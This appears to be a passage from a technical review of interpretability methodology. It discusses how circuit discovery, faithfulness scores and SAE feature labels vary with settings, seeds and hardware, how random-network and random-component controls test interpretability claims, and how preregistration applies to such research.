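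In their study of variance in circuit discovery, Wu and colleagues tried to reduce the noise by improving the scores. Their method, conductance-based EAP (CEAP), corrects a flaw in how EAP-IG averages gradients. Suppose the input moves from corrupted to clean in two steps. The value carried by connection A goes from 0 to 3 and then to 4, but the output stops responding once the value reaches 3. A's true effect is 3. EAP-IG multiplies the total change by the average gradient, while CEAP multiplies each gradient by the change during its own step:

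$$\text{EAP-IG: } 4 \times \tfrac{1+0}{2} = 2 \qquad\qquad \text{CEAP: } 1 \times 3 + 0 \times 1 = 3$$

Suppose connection B rises steadily from 0 to 2.5 and the output rises with it throughout. Both methods give B a score of 2.5, so EAP-IG ranks B above A although A matters more. Wu and colleagues proved that when the output is a sum of separate contributions, CEAP's formula always ranks connections correctly, while EAP-IG's can fail to.

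Wu and colleagues tested CEAP on four models, the largest with 2.8 billion parameters, by drawing four samples of 1,000 prompts from a pool of about 10,000. The circuits CEAP found in different samples overlapped at least as much as those from EAP-IG and were about as faithful. The size of the improvement is hard to state because they plot the comparison but give no overall average. They also handled each prompt template separately, which removes one source of variation from the comparison.

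Wu and colleagues had good reason to separate the templates. When they found a circuit for each prompt in GPT-2 small's agreement task, the prompts fell into two groups of templates, and circuits overlapped substantially within a group but hardly at all between groups. They also examined models that OpenAI researchers had trained to have few non-zero weights, hoping these models would have to use one circuit for all templates, but found no strong evidence that they did. They conclude that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable because people can phrase a task in countless ways.

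This seems to conflict with the overlap of 0.80 that Méloux and colleagues found for paraphrased prompts, but they averaged scores over whole datasets, while Wu and colleagues compared single prompts. A circuit found by averaging over several templates may well be stable even if the model doesn't use exactly that circuit for any single template.

### Changed settings

With the data held fixed, Méloux and colleagues ran seven versions of the analysis on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and compared each circuit with the most typical of the seven. The lowest overlap was 0.09 for greater-than and 0.07 for IOI. These circuits are very small, so a few differing connections lower the index a lot. In the greater-than case, circuits of 10 and 28 connections shared three, but the index would have been only 0.36 even if they had shared all ten. In the IOI case, circuits of six and nine connections shared one.

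Méloux and colleagues collected 330 circuits for the greater-than task in GPT-2 small, found under many combinations of settings. Only 464 of the network's 32,491 connections appeared in any of these circuits, and 94 appeared in at least 30% of them. An analyst who uses only one combination gets an unreliable list of connections, but the list comes from a small part of the network.

In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) asked whether changes in settings also alter the conclusion a reader would draw. The question comes from the European Union's AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to document the systems' general logic. If a provider files an account based on a circuit, a second competent analyst should be able to produce a compatible account.

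Mahale ran a multiverse analysis of the IOI task in GPT-2 small and varied seven things:

- the objective used to score connections (seven options)
- the replacement for removed signals (seven options)
- the way of corrupting the prompts (four options, for the five replacements that use corrupted prompts)
- the measure of the circuit's quality (four options)
- the threshold for choosing the circuit's size (three options)
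- the version of the prompt (two options)
- the seed that selects the prompts (five options)

Every option came from a published implementation. Mahale preregistered all 18,480 combinations along with the pass marks, and drafted an abstract for each possible outcome before the main run. An error in the software library crashed every run with one of the seven objectives, which left 15,840 combinations. The rule for choosing a size then found no acceptable circuit in 8,279 cases, so the results cover 7,561 combinations. One quality measure, comprehensiveness, kept nearly all its circuits and so supplied 52% of the results instead of the planned 25%.

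A fixed program turned each circuit into a short statement about which layers dominate (early, middle or late) and how large the circuit is (sparse, moderate or distributed). If $n_c$ of the $N$ combinations lead to statement $c$, the share of pairs that disagree is

$$F = 1 - \frac{\sum_c n_c(n_c - 1)}{N(N-1)}$$

Mahale found that 73% of pairs disagreed, far above the preregistered threshold of 20%. With nine possible statements, the highest possible rate is about 89%. The most common statement, a distributed circuit mainly in early layers, accounted for 41% of the results. The next, a sparse circuit mainly in late layers, accounted for 28%. Mahale proposes that a provider should file a statement only if a large enough share of defensible analyses support it. Even the loosest preregistered standard required 80%.

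Much of the disagreement comes from circuit size. The rule chose circuits with between 10 and 10,000 connections, and the statement included the size. With size left out of the statement, 57% of pairs still disagreed about the layers. When Mahale also compared only circuits with the same number of connections, 27% disagreed (confidence interval 25.5% to 28.6%). This last figure is the fairest measure of how often the settings alone change where in the network the analysis locates a behavior.

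The 27% is an average across circuit sizes with very different results. Circuits with 5,000 or more connections touch so many components that they all get the same statement. Among circuits with up to 2,000 connections, between 34% and 58% of same-sized pairs disagreed when the statement included the size class.

Circuit size also affects Mahale's figure for structural overlap, a median Jaccard index of 0.04. A circuit of 10 connections and one of 10,000 cannot score above 0.001, even if the larger contains the smaller. About 18% of all pairs have these two sizes.

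Mahale predicted in the preregistration that statements from discovered circuits would be about as unstable as those from random circuits of the same sizes, but this hypothesis failed. At a fixed size, disagreement was 27% for discovered circuits and 42% for random ones, so discovered circuits do carry information about the network. Across all sizes together, disagreement was slightly higher for discovered circuits, at 73% against 68%. That comparison makes random circuits look stable because those with 1,000 connections or more touch nearly every component and always produce the same statement.

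No single setting accounted for most of the disagreement. The quality measure mattered most, but 59% of pairs still disagreed when it was held constant. The methods for replacing removed signals and corrupting prompts together accounted for 79% of the variation in circuit size, but holding either one constant barely reduced the disagreement between statements. A standards body that considered only how much each setting changes the circuits would probably standardize the wrong settings.

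Fixing the seed reduced disagreement only from 73.2% to 73.1%. This is consistent with the large effect of seeds on SAEs, because an SAE's seed affects how it trains, while Mahale's seed only determines which prompts go into an average. The result doesn't show that redrawing prompts leaves every connection in place, because two analyses with the same seed can still differ in six other settings, and individual connections can change without changing which layers dominate.

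Mahale studied one model and one task, and says the direction of the effect in larger models is not obvious. A replication on Pythia-160m was preregistered but had not been run as of the August 2026 version of the paper, and no results appear to have been published by early December.

### Different connections, similar computation

Two circuits that share few connections may still do the same thing. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* with a simple copying task. The model reads five words, a target word, ten other words and then the first five again, and must produce the target. They drew the words from four frequency bands, from rare to common, and from a mixture of all four. With three draws for each of these five conditions in each of five Pythia models, they obtained 75 circuits.

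The circuits were found with ACDC, which tests connections one at a time and removes those that barely affect the model's predictions. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits found from different samples of the same word-frequency band had a mean Jaccard index of 0.385, compared with 0.366 for circuits from different bands. Word frequency therefore had a measurable effect, but most of the difference between circuits appeared even within a single band.

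To test whether the differences mattered, Makou and colleagues took the connections common to all conditions and added those found in only one. The added connections helped with words from other bands 81% to 97% as much as with words from their own, depending on the model, whereas specialized connections should have helped mainly with their own band. The connections found in most bands alone recovered at least 99% of the circuits' accuracy in every model except the smallest. Makou and colleagues conclude that ACDC picks from a set of circuits that do the same job, and that different connections are not enough to show different mechanisms.

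To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they also trained small networks to follow one of two rules depending on a cue. They confirmed in six of these networks that the two rules relied on different components. The same analysis found differences in both the connections and their effects.

In Pythia-1.4B, circuits found with rarer words scored 92% on more common words, but circuits found with common words scored only 72% on rarer ones. Makou and colleagues attribute this difference to circuit size, since the circuits for rarer words were larger and contained most of the others' connections. The asymmetry did not appear in a second task, subject–verb agreement, where the circuits for rarer words were not consistently larger.

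Mahale replies that the circuits in the multiverse were not interchangeable. On average, two circuits were both right or both wrong on about 60% of prompts. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was only 0.015 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The circuits got similar numbers of prompts right, but not the same ones.

This reply is weaker than it looks. The smallest circuits were about 51% accurate, close to guessing between two names, and guesses agree only by chance. The largest circuits reached 95% accuracy and 92% raw agreement, but kappa was still below 0.05 because their few errors fell on different prompts. Mahale also did not test whether connections from one circuit help another, the evidence that Makou and colleagues rely on.

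The discovery method may explain part of the conflict. Mahale used gradient-based methods related to EAP. In models above 160 million parameters, Makou and colleagues found that EAP-IG circuits matched in size to ACDC's recovered only 2% to 15% of the model's accuracy, compared with 79% to 99% for ACDC. Both studies can be right, because circuits that perform a task well can differ in their connections and still share a mechanism, while many published combinations of settings produce circuits that barely perform the task.

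### Faithfulness scores that prefer the worse circuit

Choosing the most faithful of several candidate circuits works only if the faithfulness score is reliable. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) found that apparently minor changes in how researchers remove the rest of the network can strongly affect the score, so it reflects the researcher's choices as well as the circuit.

Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested whether faithfulness scores rank circuits correctly. The score measured how closely a circuit's predicted probabilities matched the full model's. They compared pairs of equal-sized circuits and checked whether the one with the higher score also gave the same answers as the full model more often on new prompts. Among circuits from four discovery methods, the higher-scoring circuit matched the full model's answers less often than the other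 circuit in 13% to 24% of pairs.

Geng and colleagues also made controlled changes to circuits that researchers had already identified, so no discovery method was involved. For greater-than, the score was higher for the worse circuit in 4% of pairs when signals from other prompts replaced those outside the circuit, and in 53% when zeros replaced them. In the pairs misranked with zeros, the higher-scoring circuit agreed with the model 26 percentage points less often, on average, than the other circuit. They argue that unusual replacement values force the circuit to work under conditions that never occur in the full network. Restoring selected original signals in 100 persistent cases corrected the ranking in 96.

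Their test on new prompts also replaced signals with ones from other prompts. This favors scores based on the same kind of replacement, so the comparison probably overstates how much worse it is to use zeros as replacements. The errors that remain when the score and the test use the same replacement are harder to dismiss, although many are small.

Researchers also choose how much of the network to leave intact when testing a circuit. A strict test keeps only the connections in the circuit, while a looser one keeps every outgoing connection of any component that has at least one connection in the circuit. Makou and colleagues found that the looser test raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. Studies that use it may therefore overstate how well the listed connections perform on their own.

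Scores for single prompts can also be misleading. The usual formula divides the circuit's effect on the output by the full model's effect, so a perfect circuit scores 1. If the full model's preference for the correct answer shifts by 0.01 and the circuit's shifts by 0.21, the score is 21, even though the two shifts differ by only 0.20. In one prompt that Wu and colleagues examined, a circuit of 31 connections had an error of 0.27, but the error rose to around 80 when they allowed more connections. They found that extreme scores usually come from prompts where the full model's effect is close to zero. Wide variation between prompts is therefore not good evidence that a circuit is missing something.

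### Keeping the connections that recur

If many defensible analyses give different circuits, an analyst can run several and keep what they share. Makou and colleagues found that keeping the connections selected in most of their draws raised accuracy by about five percentage points. *CIRCUS* (Parekh, 2026) applies the same idea to settings. It starts with a graph of how learned features, similar to those of an SAE, influence one another on a single prompt, prunes the graph under several thresholds, and keeps only the connections that survive every time.

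If each threshold setting is stricter than the last, the connections that survive every setting are those that survive the strictest one, and the other runs add nothing. Parekh therefore combines strict limits on features with loose limits on connections, and vice versa, so that each setting removes different parts of the graph.

On Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, the surviving circuits were about 40 times smaller than all the circuits combined. Patching suggested that the surviving circuits matter, because when Parekh copied their values from one prompt to another, the output shifted towards the first prompt's answer by 19.4 on average, compared with 6.8 for random parts of the graph and 34.2 for every part that any setting had kept.

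The advantage over random connections is less consistent on a second measure, the share of total influence that passes through the circuit. With nine settings, the surviving connections scored higher than an equal number drawn at random from the combined circuits on 37 of 50 prompts in Gemma and all 20 in Llama. With five settings, they scored higher on 20 of 50 prompts in Gemma. Parekh varied only the thresholds, not the data. A connection that survives every threshold on one prompt might disappear on the next, so the method does not replace a bootstrap.

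### Scores for feature labels

Automatic scores for feature labels depend on similar choices, even when the SAE stays the same. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) tested four scoring methods on SAEs for Pythia-160M and the larger Apertus-8B, varying the text collection, the random draw of example passages, the model that writes the label, and the label's wording.

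These choices together caused more variation than the type of SAE did, for every scoring method and both models. For one method on Pythia-160M, the draw of passages alone accounted for 59% of the variation, and the type of SAE for less than 7%. A small difference in scores between two papers may therefore be weak evidence of which SAE is better.

Much of this instability does not show up in average scores. For one scoring method, the average on Pythia-160M stayed between 0.66 and 0.69 across four text collections, but individual features changed rank. For three of the four methods, the ten best-scoring features from two draws of passages overlapped about as much as expected by chance. Rewording the labels had much less effect in most cases. Van der Ben and colleagues note that a feature may score differently on computer code and on encyclopedia articles because it is specialized, but specialization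 cannot explain a change between two draws from the same collection.

A high label score for a single feature, such as the Supreme Court citations feature, is therefore weaker evidence than an average over many features. Researchers who pick the highest-scoring features for closer study should check that those features still score well on other passages.

### The same seed on different hardware

An experiment repeated with the same data, settings and seeds may still give a different result on another machine. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, studied interventions that produce the expected answer by a route the model does not normally use. They added such routes to language models and tested whether various detectors could identify interventions that used them. They then reran one GPT-2 experiment with the same code and seed on a different graphics processor.

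In the first run, 246 of 1,024 successful interventions used an added route, compared with 66 of 853 in the second. One detector's score fell from 0.72 to 0.51, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Liu and Chen attribute the change to two steps that gave different results on the two processors: a matrix decomposition and the training of distributed alignment search. Scores over all interventions, successful or not, changed by at most 0.05, so the problem was greatest among the successful ones.

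This was one rerun of one experiment that did not involve circuit discovery. Plain patching involves no training, so its results would presumably vary less between machines. For methods that include training, the result is a reason to repeat an experiment several times even when every seed is recorded. Liu and Chen report their scores only as averages over many configurations.

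## Controls on random networks and random components

A result can hold across seeds, prompts and settings and still be an artifact of the method, because a method can produce the same error every time. A null control checks for this by applying the method where there is nothing to find, such as a network with random weights. Suppose a method reports a circuit in 90% of the networks that contain one and in 10% of those that don't. A positive result then multiplies the odds that a circuit exists by nine. If the false-positive rate were 85% instead, a positive result would raise the odds by only 6%.

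The flexible alignment maps of Sutter and colleagues failed a random-network control by matching an algorithm to untrained language models. Mahale's discovered circuits did better, disagreeing with one another less often than random circuits of the same size did.

### Saliency maps from randomized image classifiers

An influential early example comes from image recognition, where a saliency map marks the parts of a picture that mattered most to a classifier's decision. The simplest kind shows the gradient of the classifier's score with respect to each pixel. If the score is $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, the gradient is $(w_1, w_2)$, so different weights give a different map. Other methods modify the gradient. For instance, guided backpropagation sets negative values to zero as it works back through the layers.

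In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested whether saliency maps depend on what the classifier has learned. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones layer by layer, from output to input, and redrew the maps at each stage. The gradient maps changed, but the guided backpropagation maps stayed the same even when every layer was random.

Two further methods, integrated gradients and gradient-times-input, gave mixed results. The outline of a bird remained visible in their maps after several stages of randomization. But the maps also record whether each pixel counts for or against the decision, and these signs became unrelated to the original ones almost immediately. The methods therefore passed only when the analyst kept the signs instead of looking only at the size of the values.

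In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained new networks to memorize them. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, although the network had learned no connection between digits and labels. Some of the maps also closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a filter that traces outlines without using a trained model. A map can therefore look convincing just because it follows the shapes in the picture.

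The test became part of normal practice. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a technical review, covers both randomization tests as ways to evaluate saliency methods. Some researchers proposed discarding any method that failed.

### Objections to the saliency test

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, argued that the test should not decide on its own which methods to keep. One of their objections concerns the structural similarity index, a common measure of how much a map has changed. For two maps A and B, it contains the factor

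$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C}$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance of the two maps, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances, and $C$ is a small constant. A low similarity counts as a pass. If a method draws pure noise, the covariance is about zero and so is the similarity, which means that a map with no information passes almost perfectly. Gradients in deep networks resemble noise, so this may be part of the reason why gradient maps do well.

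Binder and colleagues also point out that randomizing from the top down leaves the lower layers intact for most of the procedure. If those layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, the layers built on them cannot either, so an accurate map should leave the lake blank both before and after the upper layers are randomized. This is a good reason not to expect a complete change at the early stages, but it does not explain why guided backpropagation maps stayed the same once all the layers were random.

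Other tests can also reverse the ranking. When Binder and colleagues blurred the highest-scoring regions in each map, guided backpropagation was much better than the gradient at identifying the regions that mattered to the classifier.

The test's outcome also depends on the choice of pictures. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures with several objects, only one of which determined the label. Maps from the trained network focused on that object, while maps from a random network also highlighted the others. Both the gradient and guided backpropagation passed this version. When a picture contains only one object, informative and uninformative maps may both highlight it. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) concludes that a failure does not prove that a method ignores the weights in general. The network's architecture may be enough to produce a plausible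 map for the task tested.

None of these critics rejects the idea that an explanation of a model should depend on the model, but they dispute how much change to expect in the explanation when the model is randomized and how to measure that change.

### The dead salmon

Neuroscience has a well-known control of the same kind. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and ran a standard analysis. The analysis found apparent responses to the photographs in the salmon's brain because it tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests. If there is no real effect at 1,000 locations and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, about 50 will look significant.

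*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* uses the name for any case in which a full analysis returns an explanation of a system known to lack the relevant mechanism. It proposes a formal test. The researcher runs the same analysis on $B$ randomized copies of the network and computes

$$p = \frac{1 + (\text{number of random copies that score at least as high as the trained network})}{1 + B}$$

With 20 copies, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, so 20 copies are enough for a result to reach the usual 5% threshold.

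The paper applies the test to probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read a property from a network's internal state. Probes on every layer of BERT did much better than guessing at predicting whether a film review was positive. But no layer's results were statistically distinguishable from those of 100 randomized copies of the network. A random network still gives each word its own vector, so a probe can presumably learn that "awful" signals a bad review. When the probes predicted parts of speech, such as noun and verb, only the middle layers beat the random copies.

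A third experiment measured how much information was already in the input. Probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from Pythia-160m's representations of their names. The random copies kept the trained word vectors and randomized only the layers after them. The word vectors alone explained about 45% of the variation in location, which fell to 38% by the last random layer. The trained network did only slightly better than the random copies, although the difference in its final layers was about 25 times the typical spread between copies. Training the layers therefore contributed something, but most of what the probes detected was already in the word vectors.

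These results show that beating random guessing is poor evidence that BERT's layers have learned to compute information about sentiment or grammar. The relevant measure is how far the trained network outperforms the random one. The results do not show that BERT lacks this information.

### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

SAE features raise the same question, because a language model can often find a plausible label for a feature whatever its origin. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each model, they compared the trained network with three random versions:

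- one with every weight redrawn to match the mean and variance of the trained weights
- one with the same treatment, except that it kept the trained word vectors
- the original network before its first training step

They also ran the trained network on noise by giving each word a fresh random vector every time it appeared.

A language model scored 100 features from each SAE by reading each feature's label and judging which words in a set of passages had been correctly marked as activating it. In the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and random networks overlapped, while those for the noise version were close to chance. The gap between trained and random networks was wider in small models. Heap and colleagues repeated the experiment with five seeds only for the smallest model, so it is unclear how much the comparison would vary across seeds in larger ones.

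Many features in the random networks responded to a single word, such as "papers" or "trainers". Such features are easy to label, and the labels score well. In the trained network, by contrast, a feature from layer 8 responded to words about economic development. Heap and colleagues measured this difference with entropy, which is zero if a feature responds to only one token and rises as its activity spreads over more of them. Entropy increased in later layers of the trained network, but in the random networks it was generally lower and did not increase in the same way.

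One reply is that the SAEs may be describing the random networks correctly. Heap and colleagues take this seriously and show how structure in the input could survive. If the internal state is a sparse sum of directions, $x = a_1d_1 + \dots + a_nd_n$, multiplying it by a random weight matrix $W$ gives

$$Wx = a_1(Wd_1) + \dots + a_n(Wd_n)$$

The new state has different directions but the same coefficients, so it is just as sparse as the old one. An SAE could recover the new directions and correctly label them with the words they represent. Real networks also contain non-linear steps, but in toy experiments random two-layer networks made even unstructured data easier to describe sparsely. Heap and colleagues do not settle which effect matters more in language models.

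If this reply is right, the features are real but training did not create them. That would still undermine a paper that used high label scores as evidence of learned computation.

Other controls have separated trained from random networks. Heap and colleagues cite two examples. Bricken and colleagues found that label scores distinguished trained from random one-layer language models, and Karvonen and colleagues found that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that language is an easier case for random networks because words are already sparse and meaningful, whereas useful chess concepts need not be. Agreement between SAEs trained with different seeds seems to be a better test than label scores, since Gerasimov and colleagues found that the share of stable features collapsed on a randomly initialized GPT-2.

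### Sparse autoencoders with random parts

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomized parts of the SAE rather than the language model. One baseline kept random decoder directions fixed throughout training. Another did the same with the encoder, so chance largely determined which passages activated a feature. A third used a "soft-frozen" decoder, whose directions could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points.

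They tested the SAEs on how well a single feature could detect a concept, such as a profession, and on how well they could edit facts. For example, one edit should make the model place Paris in Japan without changing which language it says Parisians speak. These are the averages over three seeds for one SAE design on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B:

| SAE | Explained variance | Concept detection | Fact editing |
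|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Random decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the baselines match fully trained SAEs and that current scores cannot establish that features are meaningful. The soft-frozen SAE's label score was also close to the trained SAE's, at 0.88 against 0.90. The dictionary's size may be part of the reason, since some of its 73,728 features will correlate with almost any concept by chance.

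"Match" is too strong because the paper's headline comparison uses the best baseline for each measure. The random decoder came closest on concept detection but did much worse on fact editing. The editing score averages whether the intended fact changed and whether other facts stayed the same, so an edit that did nothing would presumably score about 0.5, only slightly below the random decoder's 0.55.

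The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than its name suggests. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a similarity of 0.6 to a learned direction perpendicular to that starting point, since $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, two random directions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02. The soft-frozen SAE could therefore learn a good deal about the model. Korznikov and colleagues raised the minimum similarity to 0.95, which still allows a similarity of 0.31 to a learned direction, and the editing score fell only to 0.68.

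Across two models, three layers and two SAE designs, the fully trained SAEs explained significantly more variance than the baselines in all 30 comparisons. They were significantly better at concept detection in 21 of 30 and at fact editing in 20 of 30. Three seeds are too few to detect a modest difference, so the remaining comparisons do not show that the baselines are as good as the trained SAEs. Six of the ten inconclusive editing comparisons come from a layer where the trained SAEs scored only 0.51, so a baseline could match them there without editing facts well.

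Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial data, where they knew the true directions. When all 3,200 directions were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while the other three SAE designs recovered almost none despite explaining about two thirds of the variance. When some directions were much rarer than others, TopK recovered 43% and the other designs 7% to 9%. These results are stronger evidence than the frozen baselines that good reconstruction does not guarantee the right features. TopK's advantage did not carry over to Gemma, where its frozen versions were again competitive, which is a reason for caution about Song and colleagues' similar results on artificial data.

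### Random attention heads and the variance of a control

The control for a claim about a circuit can use random components of the same trained network. If disabling the circuit harms a task, disabling the same number of randomly chosen components may harm it too. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu (2026) compared circuits with random heads from the same layers, because some layers matter more than others. In a small model trained to recall a code word, disabling four selected heads reduced accuracy from 84% to 15%, while accuracy was 85% after disabling four other heads in the same layer.

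This is a clear result, but it depends on which random heads the control seed selects. Xu checked this on three larger models with a test of induction, the ability to continue a repeated pattern. The input contained a random pair of tokens, and later the first member of the pair again, so the model had to predict the second. Xu had originally used one control seed and then added eight more:

| Model | Accuracy with all heads | Original control seed | Mean of eight new seeds | Range of new seeds |
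|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | 1.00% | 0.90% | 1.12% | 0.75–1.95% |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 4.80% | 6.55% | 6.73% | 3.85–15.60% |
| Pythia 1B | 4.05% | 36.05% | 8.02% | 0.65–28.30% |

The original seed was representative for OLMo 1B but not for Pythia 1B, where removing the random heads it selected made the model nine times as accurate, far above the average effect for the other seeds. Xu tried to trace the increase to particular heads but found no consistent explanation. With another seed, removing random heads cut accuracy to 0.65%, almost as low as the 0% that Xu obtained by disabling the 11 heads selected for induction. A researcher who used only that seed might have concluded that the selected heads mattered little more than random ones.

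Xu recommends at least five control seeds when the effect is large or has an unexpected sign, and considers one enough when the effect is small. But one seed can produce a small effect by chance. On Pythia 1B, a single draw near 4% would have looked reassuring and hidden the variation between seeds.

Xu's main result for OLMoE also needs more control seeds. Disabling four induction heads reduced accuracy from 4.80% to zero, but disabling one set of random heads from the same layers reduced it to 1.30%. Xu suggests that those layers contain other heads that help with induction. This is plausible, but the nine control seeds in the table, which used a looser threshold for selecting heads, mostly gave higher accuracy than the intact model. By the formula in *The Dead Salmons*, even a circuit that beats all nine random sets has a p-value of 0.1.

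### Interpreting a pass or a failure

Each control keeps some things fixed and randomizes others, so it can rule out only a particular alternative explanation.

| Control | What a clear difference from the control rules out |
|---|---|
| All weights random | The architecture and the input are enough to produce the result |
| Random layers with trained word vectors | The word vectors are enough to produce it |
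| Noise in place of words | The scoring method gives high scores to anything |
| Shuffled labels | The probe could fit any labels equally well |
| Random heads from the same layers | Any equally large set of heads there would have the same effect |

A fully random network can be too weak a control. A trained network may differ from it only because its word vectors are better, which is why the experiment on place names kept the trained word vectors in its control. Researchers can also randomize only some layers or use a checkpoint from early in training. The choice of control can determine whether a method passes, so it is safer to fix the control and the required margin before seeing the results.

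When an explanation of the trained network fails a control, its score gives little reason to credit training, so the researcher needs other evidence, such as an experiment that changes a feature and observes the model's behaviour. The explanation may still be true. For example, an SAE feature for the word "papers" may be accurate in both the trained and the random network.

Beating a random control doesn't show which of several explanations is right. *The Dead Salmons* gives a minimal example, in which a network copies an input X to two nodes, A and B, and outputs "A or B". A circuit with only A reproduces the output perfectly, as does a circuit with only B, and both would easily beat a random circuit. To tell them apart from the full network, the researcher has to intervene on one node at a time. If X is 0 and the researcher sets A to 1, the network outputs 1, but the circuit with only B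 predicts 0. Setting B to 1 instead shows that the circuit with only A is also incomplete.

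## Predictions registered before the experiment

Expecting a particular result can make an experiment less or more credible. Suppose an analyst expects to find name-mover heads in a newly trained model. If the first patching run doesn't find them, the analyst may blame the prompts, try another metric, and stop as soon as the heads appear. This result is weak evidence because the analyst might well have reached it even if the heads did nothing.

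Now suppose the analyst first writes down a prediction, such as "disabling the name-mover heads will halve the logit difference on 1,000 new sentences", and runs that test once. Success would be much stronger evidence, because the prediction could have failed. In GPT-2 small it probably would have, since Wang and colleagues found that disabling every name-mover head lowered the logit difference by only 5%.

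Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux (2023), in *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research*, distinguish two ways researchers make a hypothesis and a result agree. They can go "fishing", which means varying the experiment until it supports the hypothesis, or they can hypothesize after the results are known (HARK), which means changing the hypothesis to fit the experiment. Bell and Kampman cite a survey of over 2,000 psychologists in which 54% admitted to HARKing and 67% to selective reporting, and suggest running a similar survey in machine learning.

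Researchers can also steer a result by choosing which question to ask. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from social media. A model that predicts whether a post will get at least 10 reposts can be almost 100% accurate, mainly because so few posts do. With the same data, a model that predicts the number of reposts explains only about 35% of the variation. A researcher who tries both might publish only the first and present it as a success.

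### How much a positive result is worth

The value of a positive result depends on how often the same procedure would produce one if the hypothesis were false. Let $p$ be the prior, the probability that the hypothesis is true before the experiment. Let $w$ be the power, the chance of a positive result if the hypothesis is true, and let $\alpha$ be the false-positive rate, the chance of a positive result if it is false. After a positive result, the probability that the hypothesis is true is

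$$\frac{p\,w}{p\,w + (1-p)\,\alpha}$$

If 300 of 1,000 hypotheses about circuits are true, a test with 80% power confirms 240 of them. With a false-positive rate of 5%, it also confirms 35 of the 700 false ones, so 240 of the 275 positive results (87%) are right. With a false-positive rate of 50%, it confirms 350 false ones, and only 41% of the positive results are right.

An analyst can reach a false-positive rate of 50% without doing anything that feels dishonest. Fourteen independent attempts, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, have a 51% chance of producing at least one. Repeated attempts also miss fewer true effects, but even if they missed none, only 46% of the positive results would be right. Attempts on the same network with similar prompts are not independent, so reaching 50% would take more than fourteen. Many more are available, however, as Mahale's registered plan included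 18,480 combinations.

A well-founded expectation raises the prior probability that a hypothesis is true. If the prior is 70%, a positive result is correct 79% of the time even with a false-positive rate of 50%. The hypothesis is then probably true, but the experiment has raised its probability by only nine percentage points.

Registering a prediction helps only if it lowers the false-positive rate. If the prediction is certain to pass whether or not the hypothesis is true, $w$ and $\alpha$ are both 1 and the formula returns $p$, so the result provides no evidence about the hypothesis. A strict test is also informative when the prediction fails. With 80% power and a 5% false-positive rate, a negative result lowers the probability that the hypothesis is true from 30% to 8%.

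### Registered reports in psychology

Preregistration can be just a dated document. In a registered report, reviewers also judge the plan before the experiment, and the journal commits to publishing the result whatever it is. Psychologists have used both long enough to compare registered reports with ordinary papers.

Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, looked at the first hypothesis in each of 71 registered reports and 152 ordinary psychology papers. The results supported the hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers but only 44% of the registered reports. The 96% figure is hard to explain without selective reporting or publication, because tests with 80% power would give positive results only 80% of the time on average, even if every hypothesis were true.

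The gap does not isolate the effect of writing down a prediction, because registered reports also remove the journal's preference for positive results, which a private preregistration leaves in place. Researchers may also choose the format for hypotheses they doubt, such as disputed findings they want to replicate.

### The debate in machine learning

van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer (2021), in *Preregistering NLP research*, made the case for preregistration in natural language processing (NLP), the field that builds and studies language software. They found only four papers in the field's main archive that mentioned the practice. Under their proposal, researchers would record their hypotheses, data, measures and analysis on a site that dates the record, such as the Open Science Framework or AsPredicted. They could still change the plan later if they reported each change and the reason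 for it.

van Miltenburg and colleagues also drew up questions for error analysis, in which researchers read through a system's mistakes. Before starting, researchers would state what kinds of errors they expect and how they will choose which outputs to read. Much the same questions would suit someone about to label SAE features, who also has to choose which passages to read and may expect certain concepts.

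Søgaard and colleagues replied with a dialogue between a supporter of preregistration and a sceptic. The sceptic mainly worries that researchers will look at the data first and then register whichever hypothesis seems promising. The supporter answers that they could register before collecting the data. But most NLP papers reuse existing datasets, so the sceptic objects that this would allow only one registered study per dataset.

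This objection is weaker in interpretability. The IOI sentences come from templates, so an analyst can explore with some templates and register a test on others that nobody has written yet. With small models, the analyst can also train new networks. An analyst testing a large deployed model can easily get new prompts but not a new network, and will already know a good deal about the existing one.

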